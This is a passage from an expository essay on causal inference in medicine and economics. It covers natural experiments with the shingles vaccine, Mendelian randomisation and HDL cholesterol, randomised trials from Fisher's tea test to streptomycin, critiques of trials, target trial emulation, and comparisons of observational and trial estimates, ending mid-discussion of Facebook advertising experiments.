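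The Australian result is better evidence that the vaccine has an effect than of how large the effect is. Dividing 1.8 by 0.164 suggests that the vaccine prevented dementia in 11 of every 100 compliers, three times the Welsh estimate. This calculation is rough because the two Australian figures also come from different windows. The lower end of the interval, however, gives 2.4 per 100, which is compatible with the Welsh estimate. Chance probably made the Australian effect look larger than it is.

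*The effect of shingles vaccination at different stages of the dementia disease* (Xie, Eyting and colleagues, December 2025) uses the Welsh records again to examine when the vaccine acts. Among people with no record of cognitive problems, vaccination reduced diagnoses of mild cognitive impairment, which often precedes dementia, by 3.1 percentage points over nine years (interval 1.0 to 6.2). Among 14,350 people who already had dementia, it reduced deaths from dementia by 29.5 percentage points (interval 0.6 to 62.9).

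The second figure is hard to believe. About half of these patients died of dementia during the study, so a reduction of 29.5 points would mean that a single injection, given after diagnosis, prevented more than half of those deaths, a far larger effect than that of any dementia drug. The interval also includes effects of less than one point, and small studies that find barely statistically significant effects tend to overestimate them. The result is a good reason to investigate the vaccine as a treatment, but it doesn't reliably show how much the vaccine would help.

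In Wales the benefit was concentrated in women, and the effects in men were indistinguishable from zero in the follow-up. The Australian study found no clear difference between the sexes. Eyting and colleagues note that live vaccines, which contain a weakened virus, often have wider effects on women's immune systems. The vaccine might therefore work by stimulating immunity in general, or it might keep the chickenpox virus dormant. Patients who had shingles several times developed dementia more often than those who had it once, which supports the second explanation, but this is an ordinary observational comparison and could be confounded.

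The natural experiments in Wales and Australia concern only Zostavax, a live vaccine that the United Kingdom replaced in September 2023 with Shingrix, which contains a protein from the virus but no live virus. If the benefit of Zostavax comes from a general immune response to live vaccines, Shingrix may not share it. All four studies also come from overlapping teams led by Pascal Geldsetzer. The original trials of Zostavax never measured dementia. Pomirchy and colleagues call for new clinical trials, which could also test people of other ages.

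### Genes as natural experiments

Fisher had proposed genes as a confounder, but they can also serve as an instrument. A parent who has two versions of a gene passes one of them to each child at random. If one version raises the level of some substance in the blood, the children who inherit it have a higher level for life, as if they had been randomly assigned to it before they could acquire any habits. Mendelian randomisation, named after Gregor Mendel, who discovered the laws of inheritance, uses such genes to estimate causal effects.

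The calculation and assumptions are the same as for the vaccine. Researchers divide the gene's effect on the disease by its effect on the substance. They assume that the gene affects the disease only through that substance, which is often false because many genes have several effects. The gene must also be unrelated to other causes of the disease. Because both genes and ways of life vary between populations, researchers have to compare people of similar ancestry.

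The method helped overturn a common belief about cholesterol. Blood carries cholesterol in several kinds of particle, and doctors long called the cholesterol in high-density lipoprotein (HDL) "good" because people with more of it had fewer heart attacks. In 2009 the Emerging Risk Factors Collaboration pooled long-term studies of about 300,000 people. After adjustment for other risk factors, coronary disease was 22% less common for each standard deviation increase in HDL cholesterol, a typical difference between people. HDL particles also carry cholesterol away from the arteries, which provided a plausible mechanism.

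Benjamin Voight and colleagues tested this in 2012 with a variant of the gene for endothelial lipase, an enzyme that breaks down HDL. About 2.6% of people carry the variant, which raises HDL cholesterol without much effect on other blood fats. Voight and colleagues expected carriers to have 13% fewer heart attacks, based on the association between HDL and heart attacks in ordinary populations. They compared about 21,000 people who had had a heart attack with 95,000 who had not, and found an odds ratio of 0.99 for carriers (95% interval 0.88 to 1.11). The interval only just excludes the expected 0.87.

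They then combined 14 variants that raise HDL cholesterol and again found no clear benefit, though the confidence interval was wide. For comparison, they applied the method to low-density lipoprotein (LDL) cholesterol, which statin trials had already shown to cause heart attacks. Variants that raise LDL cholesterol increased the risk by more than the ordinary association suggested. This makes it less likely that the method fails to detect the effects of blood fats.

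Drug companies had meanwhile developed CETP inhibitors, which block a protein that moves cholesterol out of HDL particles. In a trial of 15,067 patients, torcetrapib raised HDL cholesterol by 72%, but 93 patients died on the drug and 59 on placebo, and the company abandoned it in 2006. Torcetrapib also raised blood pressure, so its failure left open whether raising HDL cholesterol helps patients. Dalcetrapib had little effect on blood pressure and raised HDL cholesterol by about a third, but it made no difference to heart attacks and strokes in a trial published in 2012. By 2017, a trial of 12,092 patients had found that evacetrapib more than doubled HDL cholesterol but also had no benefit.

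One drug of this type, anacetrapib, did work. In a trial of 30,449 patients, it doubled HDL cholesterol, and 10.8% of patients on the drug had a major coronary event, compared with 11.8% on placebo. But anacetrapib also lowered LDL and other harmful cholesterol, and the investigators would have expected about the same benefit from that alone. The genetic studies and drug trials both suggest that raising the amount of cholesterol in HDL does little to prevent heart attacks. HDL particles may still protect the arteries in some way that the cholesterol level does not measure.

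## Randomised experiments

Mendelian randomisation depends on finding a gene that affects the substance being studied, and the Welsh vaccine study depended on an eligibility rule based on date of birth. The investigators who tested torcetrapib and anacetrapib needed neither, because they could assign the drugs to patients at random.

### Why a coin toss works

In the headache table, 50% of the people who took aspirin recovered, against 60% of those who took nothing. Let Y(1) and Y(0) be the potential outcomes with and without aspirin, and let E stand for an average. The gap of −10 percentage points then splits into two parts:

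E[Y | X=1] − E[Y | X=0] = E[Y(1) − Y(0) | X=1] + (E[Y(0) | X=1] − E[Y(0) | X=0]).

The first part is the effect of aspirin on the people who took it, which is 20 points. The part in round brackets is the gap in recovery rates that would have existed between the takers and the others if nobody had taken aspirin. Most of the takers had severe headaches, so only 30% of them would have recovered without aspirin, compared with 60% of the others. The gap is therefore −30 points, and the sum is −10 points.

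Now suppose that a coin toss decides who takes aspirin. Nothing about a person can influence the coin, so X is independent of both potential outcomes, and the argument runs as follows:

1. Everyone in the treated group shows Y(1), so the group's expected recovery rate is E[Y(1) | X=1].
2. Since X is independent of Y(1), this equals E[Y(1)], the rate if all thousand people took aspirin.
3. By the same reasoning, the expected rate in the untreated group is E[Y(0)].
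4. The expected difference between the groups is therefore E[Y(1)] − E[Y(0)], the average effect. Here it is 65% − 45% = 20 points.

The experimenter doesn't have to measure severity, or even think of it. But the result holds only on average over all the ways the coin could have fallen. An invented trial with four patients, whose potential outcomes we pretend to know, shows how a single assignment can differ from that average.

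| Patient | Days in hospital without the drug | With the drug | Effect |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ada | 4 | 2 | −2 |
| Ben | 6 | 4 | −2 |
| Carla | 10 | 6 | −4 |
| David | 12 | 12 | 0 |

The average effect is −2 days. If the experimenter picks two of the four at random for treatment, there are six possible trials.

| Treated | Mean of treated | Mean of untreated | Estimated effect |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ada, Ben | 3 | 11 | −8 |
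| Ada, Carla | 4 | 9 | −5 |
| Ada, David | 7 | 8 | −1 |
| Ben, Carla | 5 | 8 | −3 |
| Ben, David | 8 | 7 | +1 |
| Carla, David | 9 | 5 | +4 |

The six estimates average exactly −2, which is what statisticians mean when they call the method unbiased. But none of the estimates is −2, and two make a helpful drug look harmful. With a hundred patients of each kind, about 95% of the possible trials would give an estimate between −2.7 and −1.3.

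In *Understanding and misunderstanding randomized controlled trials*, Cartwright and the economist Angus Deaton call this theorem remarkable because it assumes so little. It holds because the difference between two means equals the mean of the individual differences. This is not true of medians, so researchers cannot learn the median effect from a trial without further assumptions.

### Eight cups of tea

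Random assignment also lets the experimenter calculate how easily chance could have produced a result. Fisher explained this in *The Design of Experiments* (1935) with the example of a lady who said she could taste whether the milk or the tea had gone into the cup first. He proposed to give her eight cups in random order, four of each kind, and ask her to pick out the four with the milk in first.

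There are 8!/(4! × 4!) = 70 ways to choose four cups from eight. If the order of pouring makes no difference to her choice, each of the 70 arrangements was equally likely to match it, so her chance of a perfect score is 1 in 70, or 1.4%. Sixteen of the 70 give three right and one wrong, so she would get at least three right 17 times in 70, or 24% of the time. Getting three right is therefore poor evidence that she can taste the order of pouring.

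This probability comes entirely from the way Fisher shuffled the cups, so it requires no assumptions about the lady or the tea. It holds even if the cups differ in thickness or she tends to choose the first and last. If he had alternated the two kinds and she had guessed this, her chance of a perfect score would have been one in two. But shuffling doesn't protect against differences that arise afterwards. If the milk-first cups always reached her cooler, she could identify all four by temperature alone.

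Statisticians call the calculation Fisher's exact test, and it works in the same way for patients and deaths.

### Streptomycin

Tuberculosis killed about 25,000 people a year in Britain when the government bought 50 kg of streptomycin, a new American antibiotic, for the Medical Research Council to test. Two forms of the disease killed almost everyone who had them, so any recovery was evidence that the drug worked, and the Council treated these patients without a control group. Patients with tuberculosis of the lungs often recovered without treatment, so the Council needed a control group for them. There was also too little of the drug to treat everyone.

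The streptomycin trial took patients aged 15 to 30 with rapidly advancing disease in both lungs, for whom the only standard treatment was bed rest. Hill, the statistician of the smoking studies, used random numbers to draw up a separate list of treatment assignments for each sex at each hospital. *Use of randomisation in the Medical Research Council's clinical trial of streptomycin* (Yoshioka, 1998) reprints the procedure. Once a panel had accepted a patient, the central office opened the next numbered envelope, and a card inside assigned the patient to streptomycin and bed rest or to bed rest alone. The control patients never learned that they were in a study. Three specialists graded the monthly X-rays without knowing who had received the drug.

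| | Streptomycin (55 patients) | Bed rest alone (52 patients) |
|---|---|---|
| Deaths within six months | 4 (7%) | 14 (27%) |
| Considerable improvement on X-ray | 51% | 8% |
| Deaths within a year | 12 (22%) | 24 (46%) |

The X-ray figures come from *Origins of Combination Therapy for Tuberculosis* (Kerantzas and Jacobs, 2017). In *The MRC randomized trial of streptomycin and its legacy* (2004), Crofton recalls 15 early deaths among the controls. However, *A statistical note on the analysis of the 1948 MRC streptomycin trial* (Armitage, 2009) gives a ratio of death rates of 3.70, which fits only 14 deaths.

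We can analyse the 18 early deaths in the same way as the teacups. If streptomycin made no difference to anyone's survival, the same 18 people would have died whatever their envelopes contained. If we ignore the separate lists, only about 0.6% of the ways to choose 55 patients from 107 put four or fewer of those 18 in the streptomycin group. Armitage thinks Hill probably used a chi-square test, which gives a similar answer.

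Crofton, who ran one hospital's part of the trial, watched patients on streptomycin improve and then get worse as their bacteria became resistant to it. Between the sixth and twelfth months, almost the same number of patients died in each group. A later trial combined streptomycin with a second drug, PAS, and resistance fell from 70% of cases to at most 9%.

Earlier trials had often assigned every second patient to the treatment. A doctor who knows what the next patient will get can choose whom to admit. In a trial of serum for pneumonia in the early 1930s, some doctors had put older patients in the control group so as not to waste serum on them. A random list that doctors can read has the same weakness, so Hill put the assignments in sealed envelopes. The envelopes also protected doctors from pressure by desperate families. When a senior physician caught tuberculosis, the Council found him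 streptomycin outside the trial rather than interfere with the random assignment.

Matthews (2026) argues that Hill valued random assignment almost entirely as a guard against such interference and underestimated Fisher's reason for it. Fisher valued random assignment because it "relieves the experimenter from the anxiety of considering" the countless other causes that might disturb the result, because chance spreads those causes over the groups in a way the statistical test already allows for. A trial needs both protections. If the cards in the sealed envelopes alternated between treatments, the trial would have neither, since a doctor who learned one patient's treatment could predict the next patient's, and the figure of 0.6% would be unjustified without shuffling.

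### What random assignment leaves open

Random assignment does not guarantee that the two groups in a single trial are alike, as the example of the four patients shows. With 20 patients, ten of them severely ill, a random split into two equal groups puts seven or more of the severe cases on one side about 18% of the time. Many people nevertheless believe that randomising makes the groups alike, and Deaton and Cartwright quote a claim in a development-bank manual that it eliminates every other factor that could explain a difference in outcomes. Fisher knew that randomised groups could differ and recommended blocking, which means sorting the subjects into similar sets first and randomising within each set. Hill's separate lists for men and women were a form of blocking.

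The usual significance tests allow for chance imbalance, but they can fail when a treatment has enormous effects on a few people. Deaton and Cartwright simulated a treatment that greatly benefits a few people but has an average effect of zero. A test that should give a false alarm 5% of the time gave one 14% of the time with 25 people in each group, and 6% with 500. The economist Alwyn Young applied Fisher's kind of test to 53 published papers and found that 30 to 40% of the individual effects reported as significant no longer were. But Fisher's test examines only whether the treatment affects *anyone*, and policymakers often want to know whether the average effect is zero.

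People may also refuse the treatment. Suppose 1,000 people are assigned to a useless drug and 1,000 to nothing. Each group has 600 careful people with a 5% risk of death and 400 careless people with a 15% risk, and only the careful people assigned the drug take it. Ninety people die in each group, so comparing the groups as assigned correctly shows no effect. But a researcher who compared the 600 who took the drug with the 1,400 who didn't would find death rates of 5% and 10.7% and conclude that the drug halves mortality. Trials therefore usually report the comparison by assignment, called intention to treat. It measures the effect of *offering* the drug, and the division used for the Welsh vaccine can convert it into the effect on those who comply.

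Patients who drop out cause a similar problem. Suppose 50 of 100 patients recover in each group, but 20 of the patients who don't recover on the drug leave the trial because of side effects. The recovery rate among the remaining patients is 50 in 80 with the drug, or 63%, against 50% without it. An analyst who doesn't know whether the missing 20 recovered can say only that the rate with the drug lies between 50% and 70%.

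Finally, one person's treatment may affect another's outcome, which statisticians call interference. If half the children in a school receive a vaccine, the others also catch the disease less often, so the trial understates the vaccine's effect. Deaton and Cartwright describe a case in which interference reverses the result. A new way of using fertiliser raises cocoa yields, and the farmers in a small trial earn more. If every cocoa farmer adopts it, the price falls. If each farmer grows 20% more cocoa and the price drops by 30%, she earns 1.2 × 0.7 = 0.84 of what she earned before. This is a loss of 16%, although the trial found a gain of 20%.

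### An average effect of zero

Even a flawless trial measures an average. Imagine a drug whose effect depends on a gene that half of all patients carry.

| | Recover with the drug | Recover without it | Effect |
|---|---|---|---|
| Carriers | 70% | 30% | +40 points |
| Non-carriers | 30% | 70% | −40 points |
| Everyone | 50% | 50% | 0 |

If investigators ran a trial of a million people without recording the gene, they would find no difference between the treated and untreated, just as they would for a sugar pill. They would be wrong to conclude that the drug works for nobody. If they record the gene, they can compare the treated and untreated within each row, because the drug was assigned at random there too.

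Testing many subgroups creates false discoveries. If a drug has no effect and the investigators test 20 independent subgroups at the 5% level, the probability of at least one "significant" effect is 1 − 0.95²⁰, or 64%. A subgroup result deserves more trust when the investigators named the subgroup in advance and had a biological reason to expect a difference.

### Does a result travel?

Deaton and Cartwright mainly object to how people use a trial's result afterwards. A treatment usually works only in combination with other conditions, as Mackie's short circuit did, which they call support factors. The average effect depends on how common these factors are, so there is no reason to expect the same average effect in another place. For example, many governments pay poor parents to keep their children in school, but the payments can do little where no school is within reach. Estimates of how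 much such payments change attendance ranged from −8 to +38 percentage points, and 25 of the 29 were positive.

An effect found in repeated trials may still not occur in a new setting. A programme that gave very poor families livestock, training and other support had lasting benefits in five of six countries, but not in Honduras, where the chickens died. Another trial, in South India, found no benefit because the control group could get much the same help from other sources. Deaton and Cartwright cite Russell's example of a chicken that learned from long experience to expect food when the farmer came, until the morning he wrung its neck. A randomised trial would have led the chicken to the same expectation, because it didn't understand why the farmer fed it.

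Deaton and Cartwright also object to ignoring what is already known. By the 1980s, doctors had reason to think that ECMO, a machine that adds oxygen to the blood outside the body, cut the death rate among newborns with a certain lung condition from 80% to 20%. In a first trial, the one baby who received conventional care died and the 11 on ECMO lived. In a second, four of ten babies died under conventional care and none of nine on ECMO. For Deaton and Cartwright, those four deaths show the harm of insisting on randomisation. But the second trial also gives a reason to randomise. Its death rate under conventional care was 40%, half the historical figure, so comparing new patients with old ones had probably exaggerated ECMO's benefit.

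Advocates of trials have several other replies. Basu (2018) calls the need for trials in economics "beyond dispute" in *The trials of randomized control*, a commentary on the paper. Abhijit Banerjee and his co-authors defend randomisation as a way to convince people who don't share the experimenter's beliefs. Curtis Meinert, an expert on clinical trials, saw no point in asking whether a treatment works differently in men and women before someone has shown that it works at all. Results may also apply better in other places if the effect is measured on the right scale. Senn (2004) describes the statistician's hope of finding a scale on which the effect is nearly constant. For example, a drug that prevents a quarter of deaths saves five people in 100 where the risk of death is 20% and one in 100 where it is 4%, but the risk ratio is the same in both places.

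The two sides disagree less than the titles of their papers suggest. Deaton and Cartwright say they oppose only "magical thinking" about trials, and admit that observational studies have the same problem when their results are applied to new settings. Their argument is therefore a reason to prefer an observational study only if that study covers the population that the decision concerns. In a later essay, *Randomization in the Tropics Revisited*, Deaton writes that critics and proponents have learned from one another, at least to some extent.

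### Reweighting a trial for another town

Pearl and Elias Bareinboim formalised the question of when a trial's result applies to another population, which they call transportability. They start from a causal graph and mark each variable whose causes, or whose response to them, may differ between the trial population and the target population. The do-calculus then helps determine whether the effect in the target population can be computed from the trial results and observations of the target population.

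In the simplest case, the populations differ only in how common some characteristic Z is, and people with the same Z respond alike in both. With a star for the target population,

P*(y | do(x)) = the sum over all z of P(y | do(x), z) P*(z).

This resembles the back-door formula, except that the rates come from the trial and the weights come from the target population. Suppose a treatment raises recovery by 10 points in people under 65 and lowers it by 5 points in older people, and a clinic wants to use it in a town of pensioners.

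| | Effect in the trial | Share of trial | Share of town |
|---|---|---|---|
| Under 65 | +10 points | 80% | 30% |
| 65 and over | −5 points | 20% | 70% |

The average effect in the trial was 0.8 × 10 − 0.2 × 5 = +7 points. In the town it would be 0.3 × 10 − 0.7 × 5 = −0.5 points, so giving the treatment to everyone would do slightly more harm than good. The clinic should give it only to the younger patients.

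As with the kidney stones, the numbers alone don't determine whether to adjust. Suppose the trial recorded hearing aids instead of age. People with hearing aids would have benefited less from the treatment, because they were older. Now suppose another town has the same mix of ages as the trial but more hearing aids, because its council pays for them. Reweighting by hearing aids would treat the town as older than it is and underestimate the benefit, while the trial's unadjusted average would be correct.

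Deaton and Cartwright object that these methods require the knowledge of causes that randomisation was supposed to make unnecessary. They are largely right, though the methods do not require a complete list of causes. A characteristic that changes the treatment's effect can be left out if it is equally common in both populations within each age group. But the trial cannot show whether this is true, so someone has to know enough about the town to judge.

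Reweighting also requires that the trial included every kind of person found in the target population. The streptomycin trial admitted nobody over 30, so it provides no death rate for 70-year-olds to reweight. A doctor deciding whether to treat a 70-year-old would have to rely on what she knew about how the drug acts on the bacteria and how well older people tolerate it.

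## Observational studies and trials of the same question

For many treatments nobody has run a trial, so doctors and officials have to rely on observational studies. Where both kinds of study exist, researchers can check how often the observational findings matched those of later trials.

### Hormones and the heart

Hormone therapy replaces the oestrogen that a woman's body stops making at menopause, usually with a second hormone, a progestin. According to *Randomized Trials Built on Sand*, American prescriptions rose from 13.6 million in 1982 to 31.7 million in 1992, partly because several observational studies had found less heart disease among women who took hormones. A 1998 summary of such studies put the relative risk of heart disease with the combined therapy at 0.66 (95% interval 0.53 to 0.84). The Nurses' Health Study, one of the most influential of these studies, has sent questionnaires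 to more than 100,000 American nurses every two years since 1976.

The Women's Health Initiative, a large American trial, then assigned 16,608 women aged 50 to 79 to combined hormones or a placebo. The investigators stopped it in 2002, after an average of 5.2 years, because the harms outweighed the benefits. The hazard ratio for coronary heart disease, which is the rate in the hormone group divided by the rate in the placebo group, was 1.29 (1.02 to 1.63).

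Confounding was an obvious possible explanation, since women who chose hormones tended to be richer and healthier. But the studies also differed in when follow-up began. Suppose, using invented figures, that 10,000 women start taking hormones while 10,000 similar women do not, and that the hormones trigger heart attacks early on in women whose arteries are already diseased.

| Heart attacks | Hormones | No hormones |
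|---|---|---|
| Year 1 | 60 | 20 |
| Years 2 to 5 | 48 | 80 |
| All five years | 108 | 100 |

A study that recruits women in year 2 and compares current users with non-users finds 40% fewer heart attacks among the users, because the most vulnerable users had their heart attacks before recruitment. A study that follows everyone from the time the users take their first tablet finds 8% more heart attacks among the users.

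Hernán, Alonso and colleagues (2008), in *Observational studies analyzed like randomized experiments*, reanalyzed the nurses' data, treating each questionnaire as the start of a new trial. Among women who had not recently used hormones, they compared those who then started with those who did not, and kept each woman in her original group even if she later started or stopped. The hazard ratio for starting versus not starting was 1.42 (0.92 to 2.20) in the first two years and 0.96 (0.78 to 1.18) over the whole follow-up. The apparent protection almost disappeared, and the early rise in risk resembled the one in the trial.

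The Women's Health Initiative also followed 53,054 women outside its trial. *Combined postmenopausal hormone therapy and cardiovascular disease* reports that hazard ratios adjusted only for age were 39% to 48% lower in this group than in the trial. Once the analysts accounted for confounders and the time since each woman had started hormones, the results were similar, though some difference remained for stroke.

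Some of the disagreement may reflect real differences between the women studied. Most women in the trial started hormones long after menopause, as *Menopausal Hormone Therapy and Cardiovascular Risk* notes, and the therapy may be safer for younger women. In the re-analysis of the nurses, the hazard ratio was 0.84 for those within ten years of menopause and 1.12 for the others, but the difference could be due to chance. *A systematic review and meta-analysis of effects of menopausal hormone therapy* compared 26 trials with 47 observational studies. Both found more blood clots in the veins, but only the observational studies found fewer heart attacks. The women in the trials were older and had more existing illness.

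### The trial nobody ran

Hernán's method is now called target trial emulation. The researcher first writes the protocol of the trial she would run if she could, including who may enter, which treatments she will compare, when follow-up starts and what counts as an outcome. She then matches each item to its nearest equivalent in the records. Random assignment has no equivalent, so she adjusts for confounders and hopes she has measured the important ones.

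Much of the benefit comes from starting follow-up at the moment a patient qualifies and is assigned to a treatment group. To see what goes wrong otherwise, suppose that ten of 1,200 patients die every month regardless of treatment. After six months, half of the 1,140 survivors start a useless drug. By the end of the year, 30 of the 570 users have died, or 5%. If the analyst puts everyone else in the comparison group from the first day, that group has 90 deaths among 630 people, or 14%. The drug appears to prevent almost two-thirds of deaths, because patients had to survive six months to become users. Epidemiologists call this immortal time bias. Wang, Tang and colleagues (2026), in *Concordance between target trial emulation and randomised controlled trials*, cite a review that found this bias in 57% of the observational studies it examined.

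### Semaglutide and Alzheimer's disease

An emulation with a sensible starting date can still be confounded. Semaglutide, the drug in Ozempic, treats diabetes and obesity by imitating GLP-1, a hormone that the gut releases after meals. In 2024 Rong Xu and colleagues emulated target trials using the records of about a million Americans with type 2 diabetes. Over three years, the hazard ratio for a first diagnosis of Alzheimer's disease was 0.33 for people who started semaglutide compared with those who started insulin, and 0.59 (0.37 to 0.95) compared with those who started other GLP-1 drugs. Experiments on animals also suggested a benefit.

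The manufacturer, Novo Nordisk, paid for two trials in people aged 55 to 85 with mild symptoms and test-confirmed Alzheimer's disease. *Efficacy and safety of oral semaglutide 14 mg (flexible dose)* (2026) gives the results for all 3,808 participants. The main outcome was the change over two years in their score on an 18-point scale of impairment. Their average score at the start was 3.7.

| | evoke | evoke+ |
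|---|---|---|
| Participants (semaglutide, placebo) | 928, 927 | 976, 977 |
| Average worsening on semaglutide | 2.3 points | 2.2 points |
| Average worsening on placebo | 2.3 points | 2.1 points |
| Estimated difference (95% interval) | −0.08 (−0.35 to 0.20) | 0.10 (−0.17 to 0.38) |

Averaging the two trials gives a difference of 0.01, with an interval of roughly −0.2 to 0.2. Semaglutide therefore slowed the decline by at most a tenth, and probably not at all.

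The association in the health records may have been confounded. Advanced diabetes raises the risk of dementia, and doctors give insulin to people who have it. They may also hesitate to start a forgetful patient on a new injection. The benefit shrank when the comparison group took similar drugs, as we would expect if there were confounding. The E-value is 2.8 for the estimate of 0.59, but 1.3 for the upper end of its interval, 0.95. The shingles vaccine studies could use a birthday rule to separate the vaccinated from the rest, but no comparable rule determined who received semaglutide.

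The other reading is that the records and the trials addressed different questions. The patients in the records had diabetes and no diagnosis of dementia, whereas everyone in the trials already had symptoms of Alzheimer's disease. A drug might prevent the disease but be unable to slow it once symptoms have appeared. *Semaglutide in cognitive dysfunction* argues for this view, and some randomised data support it. In 2022 Caroline Nørgaard and colleagues pooled three trials that had tested the effects of semaglutide and a related drug on the heart in 15,820 people with diabetes. Fifteen people on the drugs developed dementia, compared with 32 on placebo. But 47 cases is a small number, and the trials recorded dementia only as an adverse event.

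The timing is evidence against prevention as an explanation for the association in the health records. Alzheimer's disease develops in the brain for a decade or more before diagnosis, so most people diagnosed within three years of starting semaglutide must already have had it when they started. To lower the number of diagnoses so quickly, the drug would have had to slow an existing disease, the effect evoke tested. It could still prevent some dementia by protecting blood vessels in people with diabetes. Confounding probably explains much of the association, and only a long trial in people without dementia could establish whether prevention explains the rest.

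*GLP-1 and GIP class drugs have neuroprotective properties* suggests a third explanation, that too little of the drug enters the brain, since its concentration in the spinal fluid was under 0.1% of that in the blood. Several markers of Alzheimer's disease in the spinal fluid improved in the trials, but the patients were no better off, as happened when irregular heartbeats were suppressed in the arrhythmia trial. A smaller trial, ISAP, is testing semaglutide before or at the first signs of the disease. According to *GLP-1 and the Degenerating Brain*, its main outcome is the level of tau, a protein that accumulates in Alzheimer's disease, over one year, so it cannot show whether the drug prevents dementia.

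### Job training

Single cases attract attention because they are surprising, so they are a poor guide to how often the two methods agree. The economist Robert LaLonde made the first famous systematic test in 1986. He used data from a 1970s American programme that had offered up to a year of training to people with very poor job prospects, including former prisoners, former addicts and women on welfare, and had chosen the trainees by lot. LaLonde replaced the randomised control group with people from national surveys and checked whether the standard statistical methods of the time could recover the trial's result. The trial found that training raised men's yearly earnings by $886. The estimates based on survey controls were often large and negative, and varied widely from method to method.

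In 1999 Rajeev Dehejia and Sadek Wahba reached the opposite conclusion using propensity scores. A propensity score is the probability that someone with given recorded characteristics receives the treatment. They discarded survey members unlike any trainee and came close to the trial's result. However, they used only the 62% of LaLonde's trainees whose 1974 earnings were known. The trial's estimate for these men was $1,794.

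*Comparing Experimental and Nonexperimental Methods* (Imbens and Xu, 2024) applied ten estimators, most of them modern, to the data on these men, with controls from two surveys, the CPS and the PSID.

| | CPS controls | PSID controls |
|---|---|---|
| Raw difference in earnings | −$8,497 | −$15,204 |
| Estimates after adjustment | All positive, several near $1,794 | $4 to $2,420 |
| Trial's result after trimming the sample | $1,911 | $306 |
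| Estimates after trimming | Centred on about $1,911 | All negative |
| "Effect" on earnings in 1975 | Large and negative | Large and negative |

Trimming means dropping people who have no close counterpart in the other group. After trimming, the different methods gave more similar estimates, but those using the PSID controls were below the trial's, a gap that could be due to chance because the samples were small. The bottom row is a placebo test, which estimates the effect of training on earnings in 1975, before the training began. The true effect must be zero, so the nonzero estimates mean that the groups must have differed in some way that the remaining variables missed. Someone without the trial would therefore have had good reason to distrust even the CPS estimates, which happened to be right. Modern methods still fail in LaLonde's full sample of men.

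Imbens and Xu contrast this with a survey of Massachusetts lottery players that recorded six years of earnings before each win. Prize size had almost no estimated effect on those earlier earnings, which makes the estimates of its effect on later earnings much more credible.

### Thirty-two drug trials

Medical researchers have since run such comparisons on a larger scale. *Emulation of Randomized Clinical Trials With Nonrandomized Database Analyses* (2023) reports results from the RCT-DUPLICATE project, in which a team led by Wang and Schneeweiss emulated 32 drug trials using American insurance claims. The team chose trials whose treatments and outcomes appear in claims, registered each protocol before analysing outcomes, and matched patients on more than 100 characteristics. A few of the hazard ratios show the range of results.

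| Trial | What it compared | Trial | Claims, unadjusted | Claims, adjusted |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| LEADER | Liraglutide and placebo in diabetes | 0.87 | 0.57 | 0.82 |
| CAROLINA | Two diabetes drugs | 0.98 | 0.92 | 0.91 |
| SAVOR-TIMI | Saxagliptin and placebo in diabetes | 1.00 | 0.65 | 0.81 |
| PARADIGM-HF | Two treatments for heart failure | 0.80 | 0.95 | 1.02 |
| IMPACT | Three-drug and two-drug inhalers in lung disease | 0.85 | 1.22 | 1.13 |

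Adjustment removed most of the bias for LEADER but not for SAVOR-TIMI. The likely reason is that the SAVOR-TIMI emulation used a much cheaper class of drug as a stand-in for the placebo, and users of that class were poorer in ways that claims do not record. In IMPACT, patients had to stop their usual treatment on the day of random assignment, which may have caused flare-ups. Patients rarely do this in ordinary practice, so the claims analysis estimated a different effect from the one the trial measured.

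Across the project, the correlation between the two sets of estimates was 0.82, and 75% of pairs differed by no more than chance would allow. The second measure divides the difference between the logarithms of the two estimates by its standard error:

z = (log HR in trial − log HR in claims) / √(SE²trial + SE²claims).

A pair agrees if z lies between −1.96 and 1.96. For SAVOR-TIMI, z is 3.16, so that pair disagrees. Imprecise studies meet this criterion more easily. The trial of dapagliflozin in kidney disease found a hazard ratio of 0.61 and the claims study found 0.80, but the pair counts as agreeing because the claims study's confidence interval ran from 0.52 to 1.26. Dropping one or two unusual pairs can also move the correlation anywhere between 0.44 and 0.86.

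The correlation was 0.93 for the 16 trials whose design the team could copy closely and 0.53 for the others. The team drew this distinction after seeing the results, which makes it less convincing than a prediction. But they also completed two emulations, including one of CAROLINA, before the trial results were available, and both agreed with the trials on every measure.

A trial's result can also be wrong. Two trials of the blood thinner rivaroxaban had nearly identical designs but studied clots in different parts of the body. They found hazard ratios of 0.68 and 1.12, while the corresponding estimates from claims data were 0.75 and 0.67. The mismatch between 1.12 and 0.67 counts as a failure of the claims data, though chance in the trial could have produced much of the gap.

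### Does close copying explain the agreement?

Heyard, Held and colleagues (2023), in *Design Differences Explain Variation in Results*, examined 29 of these pairs. They measured how much the pairs disagreed, on a scale where 1 means no more than chance, and found a value of 1.90. It fell to about 1.00 once they allowed for three features: treatment that began in hospital, where claims don't record drugs; patients who had to stop their usual treatment; and drugs that took a long time to work, since ordinary patients often stop taking them early. This is encouraging, but with ten candidate features and only 29 pairs, some combination was likely to fit well.

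The broader review by Wang and colleagues, which covered 106 pairs from 49 studies, had more mixed results. The correlation was 0.58 overall and 0.83 among the 62 close emulations. On average, the emulations were neither too favourable nor too unfavourable. The best combination of design features explained only about 10% of the variation in disagreement. Some failures had clear causes. In two emulations using veterans' records, 98.8% of the patients were men, compared with 66% in the trial, which left very few women to reweight.

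Every emulation in the review came after the trial it copied, and only 35% of the studies had a public protocol. Analysts who know a trial's result can unintentionally favor choices that reproduce it. The review cites earlier work by Lars Hemkens and colleagues, who examined 16 comparisons in which the observational study came first and found that the observational studies markedly exaggerated the benefits. Observational and trial estimates can also agree closely on average but differ greatly in individual comparisons. *Comparative effectiveness and safety of pharmaceuticals assessed in observational studies* pooled 29 reviews and found a median ratio of 0.92 between observational and trial estimates, but in 17.6% of comparisons the two differed significantly and pointed in opposite directions.

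### Advertising on Facebook

Advertising is a favourable setting for testing whether more data can remove confounding. *Close Enough?* (Gordon, Moakler and Zettelmeyer, 2022) analysed 663 experiments at Facebook, with a median of 7.3 million users each and more than 5,000 facts about every user. Each experiment withheld an advertisement from a random control group. Gordon and colleagues ignored that group and compared users who had seen the advertisement with eligible users who had not, using two methods. The first grouped users by propensity score, the estimated probability that a user would see the advertisement. The second, double machine learning, also predicts each user's purchases and combines the two predictions so that small errors in either have less effect on the result.

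The table gives the median lift, the percentage by which an advertisement raised the rate of each action.

| Action | Experiment | Double machine learning | Propensity scores |
|---|---|---|---|
| Viewing a page | 29% | 83% | 173% |
| Adding to a basket | 18% | 58% | 176% |
| Buying | 5% | 24% | 64% |

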